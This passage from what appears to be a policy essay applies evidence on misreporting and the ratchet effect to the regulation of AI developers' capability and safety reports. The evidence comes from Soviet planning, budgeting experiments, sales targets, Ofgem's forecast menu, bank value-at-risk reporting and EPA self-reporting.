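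The Soviet experience is a poor test of the formula, which never ran for long on the terms it required. It is better evidence about commitment, because planners announced a five-year arrangement and then kept revising it, usually to fix a fault that the previous version had caused. An AI regulator that promised fixed terms could face similar pressure whenever developers followed the wording of a rule without serving its purpose.

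### Bonuses in Chinese state firms

China introduced bonuses in its state-owned firms from 1978, and by 1988 they made up more than 20% of pay. Several studies from the 1990s, using a survey of 769 firms, found that the bonuses raised productivity. Zeitz (2010) objected in *Short-Run Incentives and Myopic Behavior* that successful firms were allowed to pay larger bonuses, which could account for part of the apparent benefit. The earlier studies also looked only at the period in which firms paid the bonuses.

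Zeitz assembled records for 977 iron and steel enterprises and followed them for a decade after the reform. In 1978 provincial officials had chosen some firms to try bonuses or piece rates before the rest. Zeitz matched these early adopters with similar firms that started later. Output per worker grew 4–6% more among the early adopters from 1978 to 1980, though the difference could be due to chance. By 1988 their output per worker was about 16% below that of similar firms, even though the early adopters had paid larger bonuses for only three years.

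Two other methods also showed a small gain followed by a larger loss. Zeitz estimated that the growth of bonuses after 1976 had lowered output per worker in 1988 by between 15% and 36%. The proposed explanation is that firms neglected work whose benefits would come later. The Handan steel company, for example, suspended construction of a rolling mill and sold the building materials to meet its monthly profit and sales targets and pay bonuses.

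The result calls for caution because the range is wide and Zeitz had capital figures for only 216 firms. Provinces also favoured firms with good records when choosing them for the trial. Zeitz adjusted for past performance, but a firm chosen at its peak might have declined without the trial. The ratchet effect would not easily explain the result, because by the mid-1980s both groups were paying similar bonuses and the gap was still widening. The study is more relevant to what a regulator chooses to reward. A developer rewarded for this year's test results might improve them by moving staff away from slower safety research that no test measures.

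### How far the comparison reaches

To earn bonuses or promotion, Soviet managers had to show that they had met the plan. An AI developer wants to avoid the burden that applies above a capability threshold, and may need to show only that its model falls below it. The evidence on hidden capacity is therefore more relevant to reports of dangerous abilities, while the evidence on false output figures is more relevant to reports of safeguards and compliance.

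The best-documented case of mutual discounting arose because Gosplan allocated materials. It has no close counterpart in AI, because developers buy their own chips and electricity. The nearest equivalent may be a company's estimate of how much a new safeguard would cost or how long it would take to install. If regulators routinely cut such estimates, companies would have a reason to pad them.

Developers are also private companies that compete and raise capital. A Soviet factory had no investors to impress, so little offset its incentive to understate what it could produce. Its customers could rarely go elsewhere, and Kushnirsky notes that they accepted almost any conditions to stay on good terms with a supplier. This made them willing to help with false reports. An AI company's customers can change suppliers and publish the faults they find, and its rivals would want to help them. A factory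 director could at most hope for a transfer, but developers can move or keep a model out of a market with strict rules, which limits how far a regulator can tighten its demands.

Even when firms compete, the officials who oversee them can share their interest in good news. Regional party leaders covered for factories because the factories' results also counted as theirs. A government that had staked its reputation on the success of its national AI industry might likewise be reluctant to examine a flattering report closely.

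People could count Soviet output. An inspector who doubted the tank factory's report could have gone to the yard and counted the tanks, but a regulator who doubts an AI developer's report of low capability has to work out what the model might do with better instructions or tools. The factory still misreported its output for two months in a row. The scheme probably failed because the factory won third prize in a national production contest and its workers, who knew how many tanks they had built, began to grumble.

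## Laboratory experiments on budgets and ratchets

Experimenters can measure people's ability, or assign them one, and compare it with what they report or produce when money is at stake. Historians have to infer how much a Soviet factory director held back, because nobody can now establish how much the factory could have produced.

Much of this work concerns participative budgeting, in which subordinates help set the targets their superiors will judge them by. Companies budget this way because people usually know their own jobs better than their superiors do. But it also lets subordinates ask for easy targets, as Soviet factory directors did. An AI developer that writes the safety framework it will later have to follow is in a similar position.

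### Whether truth-inducing pay reduces slack

In a typical experiment, a student practises a simple task, such as decoding symbols with a key, and estimates how many items they will complete in the paid round. The experimenter explains how pay will depend on the budget and the result. The student then proposes a budget, does the work and is paid. If the student expects to complete 50 items and proposes 40, the experimenter records 10 items of slack.

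Researchers usually compare two pay schemes. "Slack-inducing" pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for each item above the budget. If the bonus is 10 cents, the student earns an extra $1 by proposing 40 and nothing extra by proposing 50. "Truth-inducing" pay follows the Soviet bonus formula. Suppose it gives 10 cents for each budgeted item and 5 cents for each item beyond the budget, and deducts 15 cents for each item short of it. The student then earns $4.50 by proposing 40 and $5 by proposing 50.

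Mark Young reported in 1985 that risk-averse participants built more slack into their budgets than other participants. In 1988 William Waller found that truth-inducing pay reduced slack among risk-neutral participants but not among risk-averse ones. This fits the theory of the Soviet formula, which predicts that cautious enterprises will choose lower targets. Both researchers treated risk aversion as a stable trait, which experimenters traditionally infer from choices such as those between lotteries. If caution depends on the situation, a regulator could not use a developer's boldness in business to predict its response to such a formula.

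Chee Chow, Jean Cooper and Waller also varied what the superior knew in a 1988 experiment. Truth-inducing pay led to significantly less slack when the superior did not know how well the subordinate could perform, but slack did not differ significantly between the two pay schemes when the superior did know. By analogy, a regulator would gain most from a payment formula for abilities that outsiders cannot yet measure well.

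In 1991, Chow, Cooper and Kamal Haddad extended the design to several periods and added a ratchet, which used current performance to set later standards. As with the Soviet formula, truth-inducing pay cannot by itself remove the incentive the ratchet creates.

Superiors may be able to reduce slack without a special formula. *Using budgets for performance evaluation* describes an experiment in which slack disappeared when superiors used the same budget both to allocate resources and to judge performance. Subordinates also worked harder and performed better. One likely reason is that a subordinate who proposed an easy target also gave up resources. When superiors did not allocate resources by budget, showing co-workers each other's budgets and results also reduced slack. A regulator could copy the first arrangement only if it could allocate something developers wanted, such as public contracts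 or access to government computers.

Truth-inducing pay may also change how people judge slack. Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, asked participants for their moral views after a budgeting experiment. Participants under a slack-inducing pay scheme built relatively large amounts of slack into their budgets, yet on average they judged significant slack to be unethical. Participants under a truth-inducing scheme did not, on average, judge it unethical. Perhaps they came to see the budget as a financial calculation in which no choice was dishonest. If so, a payment formula with badly chosen coefficients could be worse than no formula, because it would weaken people's scruples and still reward a false report.

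### What people will give up to report honestly

Slack-inducing pay gives participants a reason to propose the lowest budget they can, but many propose budgets well above that. Standard economic models don't easily explain this. Chow and colleagues mentioned personal integrity and an aversion to lying as possible reasons, and later experimenters tried to measure how much money people would give up to act on them.

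In these later experiments, participants often report costs instead of doing a work task. Suppose a project may cost anything from $4 to $6, and only the manager learns that it will cost $4.50. The firm pays whatever the manager reports. Researchers call this arrangement a trust contract. A manager who cares only about money reports $6 and keeps $1.50. One who reports $5 keeps 50 cents, giving up two thirds of the possible gain.

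Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser ran three experiments of this kind in 2001. Participants often gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly, and they generally did not lie more as the payoff to lying rose. This fits Kartik's model of costly lying better than models in which the reporter cares only about money.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* also reports that participants were less truthful when their pay depended more strongly on what they reported. They were more truthful when their peers were honest, but strong incentives weakened this effect.

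People lie to different degrees even in very simple settings. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012), in *Lies in Disguise*, had participants roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but they could estimate the amount of lying across the group because honest people would report the worst-paying number one time in six. They estimated that 39% of participants were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Because people differed in how much they lied, discounting every report by the same amount could not correct for the lying.

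Some of this restraint comes from a wish to look honest. *Honest Lies* describes an experiment in which participants predicted die rolls, earned money for accurate predictions under a scoring rule, and then reported the results. Anyone who planned to report high rolls could have earned more by predicting them. Few did, although many clearly cheated when reporting. 95% of participants gave up money to appear honest, but only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself. Once participants had made themselves look honest, they cheated as much as possible.

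A regulator that pays developers for accurate forecasts has another reason not to let them report the outcomes themselves, because a sensible forecast is weak evidence that the outcome reported later is true.

### How monitoring changes honesty

A firm can check managers' cost reports with an information system, such as an accounting system that gives the owner a rough estimate of true costs. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, proposed that managers weigh the benefit of appearing honest against the benefit of misreporting. An information system helps the owner judge how honest a manager is, so a manager who wants to appear honest has a reason to lie less.

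Hannan and colleagues found that participants reported more honestly with an information system than without one, but less honestly under a precise system than under a coarse one. Greater precision can make it more expensive to look honest. Suppose the true cost is $4.20 and a coarse system shows the owner only that it is below $5. The manager can report $4.99 and still look honest. If a more precise system shows that the cost is below $4.50, the manager has to give up about 50 cents more to look honest, and may decide that it isn't worth the money.

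This result depends on the owner being unable to punish a manager whose report looks false. A regulator that can impose fines can also use precise information to penalize false reports. But where officials can do little about the reports they receive, as with voluntary disclosures, a detailed check might make some companies stop trying to look candid.

Other experiments have found that monitoring can backfire for different reasons. In one, an information system reduced honesty when the manager's report determined whether the firm made a profit or a loss, but increased it otherwise. In another, with 140 participants, monitoring was associated with more slack under performance-based pay. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* found no significant effect from making auditors more effective.

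How people interpret the decision to monitor them may affect how honestly they report. In most of these experiments the researcher imposes the system, whereas in a company someone chooses it. *Can the Superior's Choice of an Information System Diminish its Behavioral Benefit?* (2021) raises the question of whether that choice undoes some of the gain in honesty. *Think Twice before Going for Incentives* offers evidence on a related decision, a principal's choice of whether to pay people for truthful cost reports. The payment made reports more truthful, but the decision to offer it had the opposite effect because it signalled that other people were not being honest. An AI rule introduced after a scandal could similarly signal to developers that their rivals are not being honest.

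### Whether a company would be as honest as a student

Participants in these experiments decide for themselves and bear the consequences, whereas a developer's risk report passes through testers, managers, lawyers and executives. If five people each had an independent 39% chance of being strictly honest, as in the die experiment, the chance that at least one was honest would be 92%. That person could object to a false report or tell the authorities. But companies choose their own staff, and a manager can remove someone from the team or have a colleague rewrite a paragraph of the report.

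People also find it easier to lie for a group. In one set of experiments, managers reported less honestly when they shared the benefit of budget slack with someone else, which may have let them think of the lie as a favour. An employee who understates a model's abilities can likewise think of it as protecting colleagues' jobs. The employee may gain very little directly, so a rule that rewards the company for lying may not show up in any one employee's pay.

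Experiments with groups still differ greatly from corporate decisions. *Budgetary Slack Creation and Task Performance* (2004) compared individual and collective budgeting, with 79 students working alone and 216 working in groups of three. Such groups have no hierarchy, lawyers or shareholders.

*How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward?* (2019) gives another reason for doubt. Participants played investors and managers. After an investor put money in, the manager learned the production cost privately, chose their own pay and reported the costs. Some managers reported a single total, while others had to itemise, with or without discretion over the figures. If managers disliked lying itself, they should have taken less when concealing their pay required a false figure. The first of two experiments found no such additional effect. The finding is relevant to AI reports because they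 can mislead readers without containing a false statement.

Honesty may also depend on who a lie would harm. A participant who pads a cost report takes a dollar or two from another person, and concern for that person explains some of the honesty researchers observe. A false AI report might contribute to deaths, but only with a small probability, and the victims would be strangers. Some employees would probably refuse to take that risk for any amount of money. Others might find a remote chance of harm easier to ignore than a certain loss to someone in the same room. The budgeting experiments can't show which reaction is more common, because lies in them don't put anyone at risk of serious harm.

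Concern for reputation does something to keep reports honest, but how much depends on what readers can find out. In one budgeting experiment, it restrained slack less when the superior knew less about the subordinate's ability, whereas the effect of ethical concerns did not weaken. Reputation would therefore be the weakest safeguard for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as a claim that testers tried hard to find a dangerous ability.

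### Direct tests of the ratchet effect

In the first experiments on the ratchet effect, participants often did not behave as the theory predicts. *The Ratchet Principle in a Principal Agent Game with Unknown Costs* (Chaudhuri, 1998) reports an experiment that closely follows the two-period models, with a principal who sets an output quota in each period for an agent with high or low costs. Most low-cost agents revealed their costs in the first period. They seldom suffered for it, because principals rarely raised their quotas afterward.

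Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, found much more hiding among students and managers in China, some of whom had dealt with planners at work. In the first period, highly productive firms tended to produce less than was best for them in that period, to avoid a harder target in the second. Participants learned to do this gradually, and some never did. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by five, participants behaved more strategically from the start. Managers also behaved more strategically when the instructions spoke of planners and managers instead of using neutral terms, but the wording made little difference to students.

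Both results suggest that ordinary experiments, which pay students small sums, understate how quickly experienced companies would learn to hide their capabilities. An AI developer has far more at stake than a student participant and employs people to anticipate what regulators will do.

In Charness, Kuhn and Villeval's experiment, workers chose high or low output, and a firm saw the choice before deciding how much to charge the worker in the second period. Without competition, able workers hid their ability by choosing low output 62% of the time. They almost never did so when there were more firms than workers or more workers than firms. A firm that has to bid for workers cannot easily take all of an able worker's gain, and a worker who has rivals for a job may need to show ability to get it.

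Morita and Mori (2020), in *A discount factor and the ratchet effect*, repeated much of this design at a Japanese university, without competition, and varied the probability that the second stage took place (100%, 50% or 20%). An able worker earned 12.5 points more in the first stage by showing high output. The firm then charged a fee of either 30 or 66 points in the second stage, so a worker who looked weak could save 36. A worker who expected the high fee after high output and the low fee after low output should therefore have hidden their ability whenever the probability of a second stage was above 12.5/36, or about 35%.

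| Chance of a second stage | Prediction | Able workers who hid | High fee after high output | High fee after low output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Hide | 37% | 81% | 9% |
| 50% | Hide | 4% | 72% | 20% |
| 20% | Reveal | 5% | 84% | 16% |

Morita and Mori treat the middle row as contradicting the theory, but the firms' behaviour can explain it. When the chance of a second stage was 50%, firms did not always charge able workers the high fee, and they sometimes charged it after low output. High output raised the chance of the high fee by only 52 percentage points. Hiding therefore saved a worker 0.5 × 0.52 × 36 points on average, or about 9, which is less than the 12.5 it cost. When a second stage was certain, hiding saved about 26 points, well above its cost, yet able workers revealed themselves 63% of the time.

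Only 34 people played able workers, each for 20 rounds, and the differences between treatments fall slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance when each person is treated as one observation. Workers who rated their own mathematical ability higher were more likely to hide, which again suggests that some workers were candid because they did not see the advantage of hiding.

### Hiding real ability

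In the experiments above, researchers told participants whether they were able or weak. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, used real work instead. They paid people at a Texas university to stuff and seal fundraising letters for the alumni association in two 10-minute periods, with screens between the desks. The 42 people in the comparison group earned 20 cents a letter in both periods and completed an average of 34.6 letters each in the first. This average gave an estimate of what people could do when they had no reason to hold back.

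Another 45 people learned in advance that if they completed more than 29 letters in the first period, they would earn only 10 cents a letter in the second. Someone with the comparison group's median output in each period would earn $11.25 by working at full speed and $14.70 by stopping at 29. This group completed fewer letters on average than the comparison group, at 29.4. In this group, 71% completed 29 or fewer, compared with 24% of the comparison group, and 36% completed 28 or 29, compared with 2%. If the two groups had similar abilities, about six in ten of those who could have passed the limit held back.

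This design resembles a capability threshold that a regulator announces in advance. Investigators could look for the same pattern in AI by checking whether an unusual number of models score just below a threshold. Such a cluster would be only a hint, since a developer might also have legitimate reasons to stop training at that point. The experiment does not test whether regulators would tighten their demands, because the rule cut pay automatically.

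Cardella and Depew then tied everyone's pay rate to the group's output. In groups of seven, the rate fell for everyone if at least four people completed more than 29 letters. Each person could now hope that others would hold back, and average output was 33.5 letters, not significantly different from the comparison group. But when groups had three minutes to talk first, 53% of people completed 29 or fewer, even though they could not see each other's work and their agreements were not binding.

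New AI laws resemble the group rule because tighter duties would apply to every developer, which weakens each one's reason to hide capabilities. But there are only about as many frontier companies as there are people in one of these groups, and the companies meet regularly through industry bodies. They could all come to report cautiously without a formal agreement.

Holding back also reduced later output. In the second period, people who had faced the individual limit completed 39.8 letters, compared with 44.6 in the comparison group. Lower pay explained little of this gap, since another group, whose rate fell to 10 cents regardless of their output, still completed 43.6. Cardella and Depew concluded that people who held back had missed some practice, which lowered their later output by at least 9%. A developer that avoids strong tests to keep its report modest likewise learns less, including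 about dangers it would want to fix, whereas one that only understates its results still knows what they are.

Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer ran a field experiment at a tree-planting firm. Workers could earn a higher rate per tree later if they planted slowly enough during a trial period. They were 20–40% less productive when the firm made no commitment than when it did, though the drop was smaller when they had less time left to benefit from a higher rate.

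Participants in most of these experiments know exactly how today's result will affect tomorrow's pay, but real schemes are often harder to follow. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) uses field and laboratory experiments to show that a complicated pay scheme can conceal a ratchet from workers, who then work harder than a fully rational person would. A vague or complicated AI rule might keep developers candid for a while in the same way. The effect would probably end once their lawyers had studied the rule. A developer that could not tell how officials would use a report might also decide to reveal as little as possible.

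## Field data from companies, utilities, banks and polluters

Companies set yearly targets for their managers and record the results, so researchers can test whether companies raise targets after good results, which accounting researchers call target ratcheting. They can also test whether managers hold back because they expect this, which is the ratchet effect. Target ratcheting can happen without the ratchet effect. For example, if a new airport brings a travel agency more customers, its manager may be able to meet a higher target with no extra effort, and so have little reason to hold back.

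### How companies revise their targets

In *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*, Leone and Rock (2002) examined budgets at one corporation. Budgets rose more after a business unit beat its target than they fell after it missed. Managers also used their discretion over accounting entries, such as when to record a cost, to offset temporary gains in profit.

Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, found the same lopsided pattern in 1,105 branch-years of data from 376 branches of a large European travel company, covering 2002 to 2006. A branch's target for the next year rose by 0.96% for each percentage point by which it beat its sales target, but fell by only 0.33% for each point by which it missed.

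This asymmetry can turn a temporary success into a loss. Suppose a branch normally just meets its target, sells 100 units more than usual one year and then returns to normal. Its next target is 96 units too high. After the branch misses that target, the company lowers it by about 32 units, which leaves it 64 too high, and the excess keeps shrinking slowly. If the branch loses as much bonus for each missing unit as it gains for each extra one, its future losses by Weitzman's method are 0.96/(0.10 + 0.33), or 2.2 times the original gain, at an interest rate of 10%. With equal adjustments in both directions, the branch would have kept at least a small part of its bonus.

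The calculation uses average adjustments, but adjustments varied between branches. Regional directors negotiated targets with branch managers without a formula, and considered how neighbouring branches had done. Where a branch's target was close to what its neighbours achieved, the next target moved by about 0.68% per point in either direction. Branches with easy targets saw large increases after good years and small cuts after bad ones. The pattern was reversed for branches with the hardest targets.

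A likely explanation is that directors took a good year at a lagging branch as a sign that it was catching up, and a good year at a leading branch as luck or unusual effort. A regulator could compare AI developers in the same way, but it would have only a handful to compare, and their products differ, whereas the travel company's branches all sold the same holidays.

Some companies go further and leave successful managers with easier targets. In *Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives*, Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues (2012) surveyed senior executives, mostly chief financial officers, at 666 companies and business units in mid-2009. They asked how likely each executive was to meet the 2009 profit target and split the sample at the median 2008 return on sales. The figures below are medians, and the middle two columns are percentages of sales.

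| Result in 2008 | Profit relative to 2008 target | Change in target for 2009 | Estimated chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More profitable, met target | +1.33 | 0 | 70% |
| More profitable, missed target | −2.78 | −2.08 | 50% |
| Less profitable, met target | +0.26 | +0.05 | 62.5% |
| Less profitable, missed target | −2.72 | −0.42 | 40% |

The more profitable companies cut targets after a miss but seldom raised them after a success, while the less profitable ones tended to do the opposite. Indjejikian and colleagues read this as evidence that companies choose not to use everything they learn, so that good managers keep earning rewards. Companies benefit from this sort of restraint in the ratchet models. However, the executives were estimating their own chances, and during a severe recession, when nearly half of the sample lowered its targets.

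The survey affects how to read the earlier studies, because a rising target shows only that a company uses past results. A higher target discourages a manager only if it is also harder to reach than the old one. *The Ratchet Effect* uses a model to show that older statistical tests can find a ratchet effect where none exists, and proposes asking managers how difficult their targets feel. By that test, its surveys found no ratchet effect among senior managers. A 2014 review by Indjejikian, Matějka and Jason Schloetzer also distinguishes raising targets from the effect on effort.

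### When salespeople hold back

The evidence is different for managers lower in the hierarchy. Bouwens and Kroos, in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction* (2011), studied store managers whose sales targets depended on the previous year's sales. Managers who were ahead after three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Those who did so were more likely to beat the next year's target than those who did not.

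The largest estimate comes from CCU, Chile's leading drinks company. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of its sales units set monthly goals as they saw fit, and some raised them much more sharply than others after a good month. The company then switched these units to a formula it already used elsewhere. The change made goals more sensitive to past sales for some salespeople and less sensitive for others. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) compares the two groups before and after the change.

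Sales rose by 19% on average where ratcheting fell by one standard deviation, a measure of how much supervisors typically differed. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales about twice as much as going from an average level to a high one. Removing ratcheting completely would have raised total sales by an estimated 34–39%, which Bojilov and colleagues regard as an upper bound because no company could credibly promise to ignore past sales forever. If AI regulation works similarly, a regulator that halves its use of past reports may recover less than half of the lost candour.

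The new formula did not end the ratchet either. It set each month's goal at 25% of the previous month's sales, plus 15% of sales two months back, 10% of sales three months back and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. These shares add up to 100%, so one extra crate sold this month raises later goals by one crate in total. As in Weitzman's model, the salesperson gains mainly by getting the commission earlier. When the formula is published, employees can predict the ratchet and plan around it.

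Daily records from after the change suggest that salespeople slowed down as they neared the monthly goal. In 507,152 observations, sales on a given day were 8.3% lower when a salesperson had already reached 80–90% of the goal than when they had reached less than 80%. Sales were 18.1% lower between 100% and 110% of the goal, and 27% lower above 120%. The company capped commission at 125% of the goal, which probably explains some of the slowdown at the top but does not easily explain why sales slowed before people reached the goal. A salesperson quoted in a union document said, "I just meet the goals".

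Brahm and Poblete's *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm* reports an earlier experiment at the same company, which changed the monthly goals of 53 salespeople so that extra effort paid better for some products than for others. Salespeople who expected little ratcheting sold more of the products that now paid better, while those who expected a lot sold less of them. The two responses cancelled out, so average sales alone would have suggested that the incentives had no effect.

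CCU may be an extreme case because it dominates its industry, so a salesperson who dislikes the goals has few similar employers to move to. In the laboratory, competition for workers nearly eliminated the ratchet effect. Bojilov and colleagues also mention a 1999 study by Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck that found no ratcheting in agricultural contracts, a more competitive setting. Trust within a company matters too. SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes research by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill on bank managers and their supervisors. Where the two trusted each other, supervisors raised targets less after good results, and managers who had already met their targets kept working more steadily.

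Senior executives and salespeople may respond differently because executives can bargain. An executive who reveals a profitable opportunity can ask for something in return and leave if the company refuses. If so, a leading AI developer that can threaten to keep its best model out of a market has less reason to hide good results than a smaller developer that, like a salesperson, lacks that leverage. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies directly compares executives with salespeople.

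### Accurate goals that managers helped to set

In *An Empirical Examination of Goals and Performance-to-Goal*, Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole (2010) studied participative target setting at 61 stores of an American retailer over 10 quarters. The company had been forecasting sales with a statistical model. Partway through the study, it introduced a bonus for meeting sales goals and let store managers help set those goals.

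Goals became lower and more accurate. Part of the improvement in accuracy came from new information, and the rest came from managers who met their goals without exceeding them. If a manager could sell 100 units but negotiates a goal of 95 and stops there, the goal matches actual sales exactly, but the company loses five sales.

The managers best placed to build slack into their goals seem to have done so. In *Electronic Companion*, the online appendix to the study, Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole (2009) report that goals were lower for managers who had run their stores longer and for those further from retirement, who had more future bonuses to protect. Skill does not seem to explain the lower goals of longer-serving managers. Among the 45 managers whom supervisors had rated, those considered more competent received higher goals, but longer service was still associated with lower ones.

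Anderson and colleagues found that goals responded about equally to good and bad results from the previous year, whereas Leone and Rock had reported lopsided ratcheting.

A regulator that judged AI developers by the accuracy of their forecasts would face the same problem. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will score 60 on a dangerous-capability test, and the model scores 61. The developer may understand its models well, or it may have stopped improving the model's test performance once the score reached 60. Because the developer has some control over the score, an accurate forecast is not good evidence that it is honest.

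### Ofgem's menu for spending forecasts

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, limits what electricity and gas network companies may charge. These companies are regional monopolies and know more than Ofgem about which cables and transformers need replacing. If Ofgem allowed whatever spending they forecast, they could ask for too much and keep part of what they did not spend.

In its 2004 review of electricity distribution, Ofgem introduced a menu of the kind economists had proposed for regulated monopolies. It first called this a sliding scale and later the Information Quality Incentive. Consultants estimated how much each company needed to invest over five years, and Ofgem scaled that estimate to 100. The company's own forecast determined its spending allowance, its share of any saving or overspend, and a fixed payment or charge. A few entries from the 2004 menu show how these terms fitted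 together.

| | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 120 | Forecast of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Company's share of savings and overspends | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Fixed payment | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| **Company's gain if it spends 100** | **4.5** | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| **Company's gain if it spends 120** | −3.5 | **−2.4** | −3.4 |
| **Company's gain if it spends 140** | −11.5 | −8.4 | **−7.4** |

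A company that forecasts 120 and spends 120 exceeds its allowance by 10. It bears 30% of that, or 3, and receives a fixed payment of 0.6, which leaves it with −2.4. If it had forecast 100, it would have received a larger payment but borne 40% of a bigger overspend. If it had forecast 140, it would have had a higher allowance but paid a fixed charge. In each of the last three rows, the company does best when its forecast matches what it will spend. Whatever it forecasts, it keeps part of each pound it saves, so it has a reason to be efficient.

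The reward for accuracy was small. If the consultants estimated that a company needed £1 billion and it actually needed £1.2 billion, forecasting £1.4 billion instead of £1.2 billion cost it £10 million over five years. Overstating by £50 million cost it only about £1 million, which an executive might reasonably pay for protection against an awkward surprise.

The matrix also rewards truth only if the forecast does not affect the regulator's estimate of 100. In practice, regulators base such estimates partly on what companies tell them, and a fairly slight influence on the estimate is enough to make exaggeration worthwhile. Suppose a company that needs 120 forecasts 140, and the regulator raises its estimate from 100 to 105 as a result. Under the 2004 matrix, the company would lose about 1.7 in total, compared with 2.4 if it had forecast 120 and the estimate had stayed at 100.

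The menu also left the ratchet in place, because it contained no promise about how Ofgem would use a company's low spending when it estimated costs for the next period.

In the price controls that began in 2013, companies generally forecast higher costs than Ofgem thought necessary. Ofgem set their allowances below those forecasts, and many companies then spent even less than the allowances. That alone does not prove the forecasts were dishonest, because companies may have later found cheaper methods, as the incentive encouraged, postponed work, or benefited from lower prices for materials and labour. In a 2020 report on electricity networks, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending in Britain, concluded that customers had paid more than they needed to, partly because Ofgem had set budgets too high.

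Ofgem dropped the incentive from the controls that started in 2021 for transmission and gas distribution, and in 2023 for electricity distribution. It considered the matrix complicated and doubted that it had made forecasts more accurate. The replacement relies more on Ofgem's own knowledge. Companies keep a larger share of savings on costs that Ofgem can estimate confidently from independent evidence, and a smaller share where it has to rely on the company's own claims. They can also face a penalty for submitting high and poorly justified costs.

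The theory of menus assumes a fixed benchmark and a single period. Ofgem had neither, so its experience does not refute the theory. An AI regulator would probably also lack both, because it would rely on developers to estimate what a model can do or what a safeguard costs, and would deal with the same developers again within months.

### Banks that overstated their risk and banks that understated it

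Large banks report a figure called value at risk, which estimates how much they could lose from trading in a day. At the usual 99% level, losses should exceed the figure on only one trading day in 100. Since the late 1990s, international rules known as the Basel accords have let banks calculate the figure with their own models and set aside capital in proportion to it. A bank that reports less risk can therefore operate with less capital.

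In a 2008 study, Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang found that the six largest Canadian commercial banks overstated their risk, although banks might be expected to understate it. They compared reported value at risk with the profit or loss on 7,354 trading days. Losses should have exceeded the reported figure about 74 times, but did so only twice. The researchers estimated that the reports overstated risk by between 19% and 79%, depending on the bank.

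In a 2017 paper using data that covered the 2008 financial crisis, Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng reported that banks understated their risk. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk more often in the following quarter. The understatement was worse at banks with large trading operations and during periods of stress across the financial system, when regulators most needed accurate figures.

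The penalties help to explain both results. The Basel rules set the capital requirement by multiplying value at risk by at least three. If losses exceeded the reported figure on five or more of the previous 250 trading days, the multiplier rose in steps, reaching four at ten such days. A bank whose true figure is $10 million needs $30 million of capital if it reports truthfully. If it reports $8 million instead, it needs only $24 million and frees $6 million at once. If its trading results follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, it should then expect losses to exceed the reported figure on about eight days a year, up from two or three. Eight such days would raise the multiplier to 3.75 and bring the requirement back to $30 million.

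A healthy bank has little to gain from a saving that may disappear within a year. But for a bank close to its minimum, even a few months of that saving could prevent it from having to sell assets or raise money from investors on bad terms. Such a bank benefits immediately, while the penalty comes later, possibly after the crisis has passed or the bank has failed.

A bank with plenty of capital may have reasons to overstate its risk. Even with an accurate model, it has about an 11% chance in any year of five or more excess losses by bad luck, which could bring a higher multiplier, questions from supervisors and embarrassment in the annual report. Reporting $12 million in the example would nearly eliminate that chance but require another $6 million in capital. That looks not worthwhile financially, so caution and reputation probably mattered more. Pérignon and colleagues pointed to extreme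 caution and to a technical fault. When banks added up the risks of different business lines, they didn't allow enough for how seldom all the lines lose money together.

Honest error could also explain some of the understatement, because a model built on calm years will fail in a crisis. To separate error from strategy, Begley and colleagues used a jump in the Basel penalties, which changes what a bank gains from understating its risks but not how hard they are to predict. They found that banks' reports changed in line with the incentive.

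A supervisor who raised every bank's reported risk by the same 30% would have corrected neither group, because this would have added to the Canadian banks' exaggeration and still been too lenient with some struggling banks. AI developers' motives could shift in the same way. A company with ample funds might overstate a new model's risk to appear responsible, then understate it a year later when a delayed release would threaten its survival. A regulator would learn more by watching each company's finances and its distance from the nearest capability threshold than by applying one correction to the whole industry.

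### Polluters that report themselves

Since the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and promptly correct their own violations. A company that meets all the conditions avoids the punitive part of the fine but may still have to give up whatever it gained by breaking the rules. These reductions resemble the ones Kaplow and Shavell analysed, and the policy has produced a long record of which companies report their own violations and what happens afterwards.

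Michael Toffel and Jodi Short used this record in a 2011 study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. They found that regulators shifted inspections away from facilities that had reported themselves. These facilities later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny appears to have been justified.

This works like a ratchet effect in reverse, since reporting bad news led to fewer demands on the company's time, and the company did not abuse the relief. But self-reporting may not have caused the improvement. A new plant manager who intends to clean up might begin by confessing to old violations, in which case the confession would reflect better management rather than cause it. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors could use a reliable sign either way, but one hoping to improve bad companies by persuading them to confess needs to know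 whether confessing causes improvement.

In an earlier study, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Immunity from prosecution also made reports more likely. Voluntary reporting therefore seems to depend on a credible threat of discovery. An agency that responded to good reports by cutting all inspections could weaken companies' reason for filing them.

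Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined the policy in 2004 and found that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Many concerned paperwork, such as a missing record or a late form. Companies may have reported small violations and kept quiet about large ones, or small violations may just be more common. An AI regulator that received many reports of trivial incidents would face the same uncertainty.

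### How easily anyone could check

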